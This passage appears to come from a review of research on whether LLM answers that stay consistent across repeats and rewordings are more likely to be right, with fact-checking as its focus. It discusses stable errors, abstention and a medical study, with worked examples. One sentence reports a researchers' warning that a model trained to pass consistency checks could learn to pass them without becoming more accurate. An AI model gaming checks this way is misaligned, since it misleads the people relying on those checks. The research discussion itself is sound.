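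On the 36 hardest questions, consistent behavior went with lower accuracy for three of the four models. There were 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on one of these questions, and its majority answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. But some of these answers were right and were marked wrong only because the scoring rule compared text. For example, one model answered "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient rule, consistent behavior went with higher accuracy on the hard questions too, by 9 to 16 points.

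About 70% of the 52 answers were still wrong under the lenient rule, so roughly 60% of the stable cases on hard questions were real errors. That figure is high partly because Mehta defined hard questions as those that the models usually got wrong. Still, it shows that stability can improve the odds that an answer is right without making it more likely right than wrong.

Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed helped GPT-5, Claude and Llama more. They answered 54–62% of the questions and were right on 87–88% of those, 6 to 14 points more than in single runs. Gemini gained only about 1 point this way, despite having the largest gap in the table. Its sequences of actions were evidently more informative than agreement among its final answers.

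Filtering out unstable answers misses the errors a model makes consistently. Each model behaved stably but answered wrongly on 5.5–10% of all questions. More than half of Claude's errors were of this kind, compared with about a quarter of Llama's. Claude was more accurate and more consistent, but a check for unstable behavior would miss a larger share of its errors.

### Errors that survive every repetition

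Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, similarly found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of errors that never varied stayed about the same or rose slightly. They tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and counted an error as never varying if the model gave a wrong answer with the same meaning in all of 15 further samples.

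This makes agreement better evidence in one sense and worse in another. Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 600 | 850 |
| Stable and wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Unstable and right | 100 | 25 |
| Unstable and wrong | 200 | 25 |
| Stable answers that are right | 86% | 89% |
| Errors that are stable | 33% | 80% |

In this illustration, a stable answer from the large model is slightly more likely to be right than one from the small model. But only a fifth of the large model's errors show up as unstable answers, compared with two-thirds of the small model's. As the model improves, consistency becomes less useful for finding the remaining errors.

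Tan and colleagues also tested a standard method that scores how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was 82–92% on errors that varied and 36–54% on errors that did not. The second range is low partly because the researchers selected those errors for showing no variation. They did not reword the questions, so some of the errors might have disappeared under a paraphrase or a negation. MetaQA is designed to catch such errors, but it missed about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers.

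A second model may help more than additional samples. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B gave one wrong answer every time. Earlier sections reported high error correlations between models, but those experiments offered only two or three options, while an open question has many possible wrong answers. The finding is therefore less encouraging for true/false verdicts, where two models that are both wrong must agree.

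### Confidence can depend on the wording too

A system that abstains must determine whether the verifier has the relevant knowledge. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested six ways of doing this, including asking the model for its confidence and asking it to review its own answer. They measured whether each method's decision to trust or reject an answer stayed the same when they added typos, extra spaces or an example question, or changed the order of the answer options. They did not test whether stable answers were more often right.

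Overall performance could look steady while individual decisions changed. When Mistral 7B reviewed its own answers to MMLU questions, its F1 for finding gaps in its knowledge was 0.50 with the original prompts and averaged 0.50 with typos, extra spaces or reordered options. But reordering the options changed the decision to trust or reject an answer on 37% of the questions.

The opposite also occurred. With one example question added, a method based on Mistral's probabilities made the same decision about whether to trust the answer on 99% of the questions. But when the method trusted the answer both times, Mistral gave the same answer only 68% of the time. A system could therefore continue to report the model's answer as trustworthy after that answer had changed. To check a claim properly, a user has to compare both the verdicts and the decisions to trust them.

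Only some of these experiments changed the wording, so they do not all test the same thing:

| Study | What changed between answers | Did it compare stability with accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Added context, with separate tests of paraphrases and repetition | Yes |
| Mehta | Nothing | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | Nothing | Yes, for repeated errors |
| Zhao and colleagues | Typos, spaces, order of options, an added example | No |

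### Making answers agree

If consistent answers tend to be right, making a verifier more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which queries a model for the probabilities of an event and a related one, such as its negation. It then replaces the first probability with the closest consistent value, which for a negation comes from the half-difference formula described earlier.

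Even combining a model's answers to a question and its paraphrase does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% for a question, 60% for its paraphrase and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Combining each answer with the next gives about 55% for the original and 65% for the first paraphrase, so they still disagree. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure on its own output, up to four times.

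Enforcing consistency rules on GPT-4o-mini's forecasts reduced violations of those rules, most of all for negation. Enforcing negation and paraphrase together reduced violations of both. But the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or better at satisfying other rules.

This does not contradict the proof that combining two inconsistent probabilities improves their total score, because the experiment scored only the forecasts for the original questions. The guaranteed gain is also small. For OpenAI's o1-mini, it averaged 0.07 to 0.08 per pair, or about 0.04 per question, on a scale where always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69. Ordinary variation in forecasts could easily hide an improvement of that size.

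Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Lunardi and colleagues had models write five lines of reasoning for each question and take a majority vote. For the models that could do this reliably, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%.

Some methods improve both consistency and accuracy, but these methods had an outside source of knowledge. The fine-tuning by Ghosh and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and BeliefBank's solver used prepared rules. ArbitrageForecaster could only draw on information already in the model. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy consistency checks could learn to pass them without becoming more accurate.

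### The consistency dilemma

The most serious evidence against choosing a model for its consistency comes from medicine. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that the more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had identified, even after adjusting for medical knowledge.

In their measure, a model produces something that should meet a condition and then judges whether it does. The measure does not involve paraphrases or negations of a claim. In one test, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the edited question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid. Scores on the 12 tests of this kind are adjusted so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

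The researchers applied the tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the medical analysis, they grouped known mistakes by concept, such as triage, the process of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. For each model and concept, they recorded:

- how often the model repeated the known mistakes
- how consistent it was in the 12 tests
- how accurate it was on standard medical exam questions, where the average was 90%

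Across 440 combinations of model and concept, the log-odds coefficient for consistency was 1.116, so a 0.2 increase in the consistency score went with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake (e^0.223 ≈ 1.25). With that increase, a model that would otherwise repeat 40% of the mistakes would repeat about 45%. Higher exam accuracy went with fewer mistakes.

The 440 combinations come from only ten models, so the result is less certain than it would be if they were independent. After correcting for this, the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.07 to 2.16, so the effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. Standard corrections of this kind tend to understate uncertainty with so few models.

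The link between higher consistency and more mistakes holds between models but apparently not within them. When the analysis compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (standard error 0.334), so higher consistency on one concept was no reason to expect more mistakes on it than on another. The study is relevant to choosing a verifier, but it gives a fact-checker no reason to distrust a particular stable verdict.

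The relationship was also substantially weaker without one of the 12 tests, in which a model has to write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and later judge it. Many of the medical mistakes were omissions too, such as broadly correct advice that left out when to seek urgent care. A tolerance for incomplete answers may therefore explain the relationship, which would then be weak evidence about consistency in general.

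Answer bias is another possible cause. In several tests, a model is asked to confirm that its earlier output meets a condition, so a model that tends to say yes will look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. They also stress that the study is observational and covers a selected set of mistakes, which may not reflect how often the models are wrong overall.

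### How consistency can point both ways

Mancoridis and Hitzig compare models after adjusting for exam accuracy, so their medical result can differ from the positive correlations among large models and forecasters without contradicting them. At a fixed level of accuracy, a more consistent model can be expected to repeat more of its errors.

The earlier identity, accuracy = 1 − W − I/2, shows why. Suppose three verifiers are each 90% accurate over a set of claims and their negations. The first contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs, which accounts for all its errors. The second contradicts itself on 10%, so it must get both verdicts wrong on another 5%. The third never contradicts itself, so it must get both wrong on 10%. The medical study measured consistency, exam accuracy and mistakes on different material, so the identity does not apply to it exactly, but the same trade-off could explain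 part of its result.

In an invented example, three verifiers each judge 100 claims in many wordings. They are always right on claims they know, guess at random on claims they find difficult, and are always wrong on claims they have a misconception about.

| Verifier | Known | Guessed | Misconceptions | Accuracy | Stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 78% | 64% |
| B | 80 | 16 | 4 | 88% | 84% |
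| C | 78 | 0 | 22 | 78% | 100% |

B has broader knowledge than A, so fewer claims are difficult for it and its verdicts are more consistent and more accurate. Across many verifiers that differ in this way, consistency and accuracy would be positively correlated, as they were among the larger models tested by Lunardi and colleagues. C is as accurate as A and far more consistent, but it has more than five times as many misconceptions. If the aim were to avoid repeated mistakes, A would be the better choice. A fourth verifier that accepted every claim would give the same verdict on every paraphrase, but if half the claims were true, it would be only 50% accurate. A few verifiers like that could make the overall correlation negative.

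Whether stable verdicts are more accurate than unstable ones depends as much on the claims as on the verifier. Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 everyday claims. It is consistently right on 800 and consistently wrong on 50, and its verdicts on the other 150 change with the wording and are right half the time. Of its 850 stable verdicts, 94% are right. Now suppose the same verifier judges 1,000 claims chosen because people often get them wrong. It is consistently right on 300 and consistently wrong on 400, and its verdicts on the other 300 are again unstable and right half the time. Only 43% of its stable verdicts are right, so they are less reliable than its unstable ones.

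Wu and colleagues found a sizable group of questions on the statistics benchmark with low accuracy but stable answers, which they attribute to misconceptions that models share. Since these were multiple-choice questions, a preference for one option could also have contributed.

Professional fact-checkers often investigate a claim because many people believe and repeat it, and such a claim is also likely to appear often in a model's training data. Fact-checkers are likely to meet more of these claims than a general benchmark contains, so accuracy rates for stable answers to ordinary questions may overstate how accurate stable answers are on the claims that most need checking.
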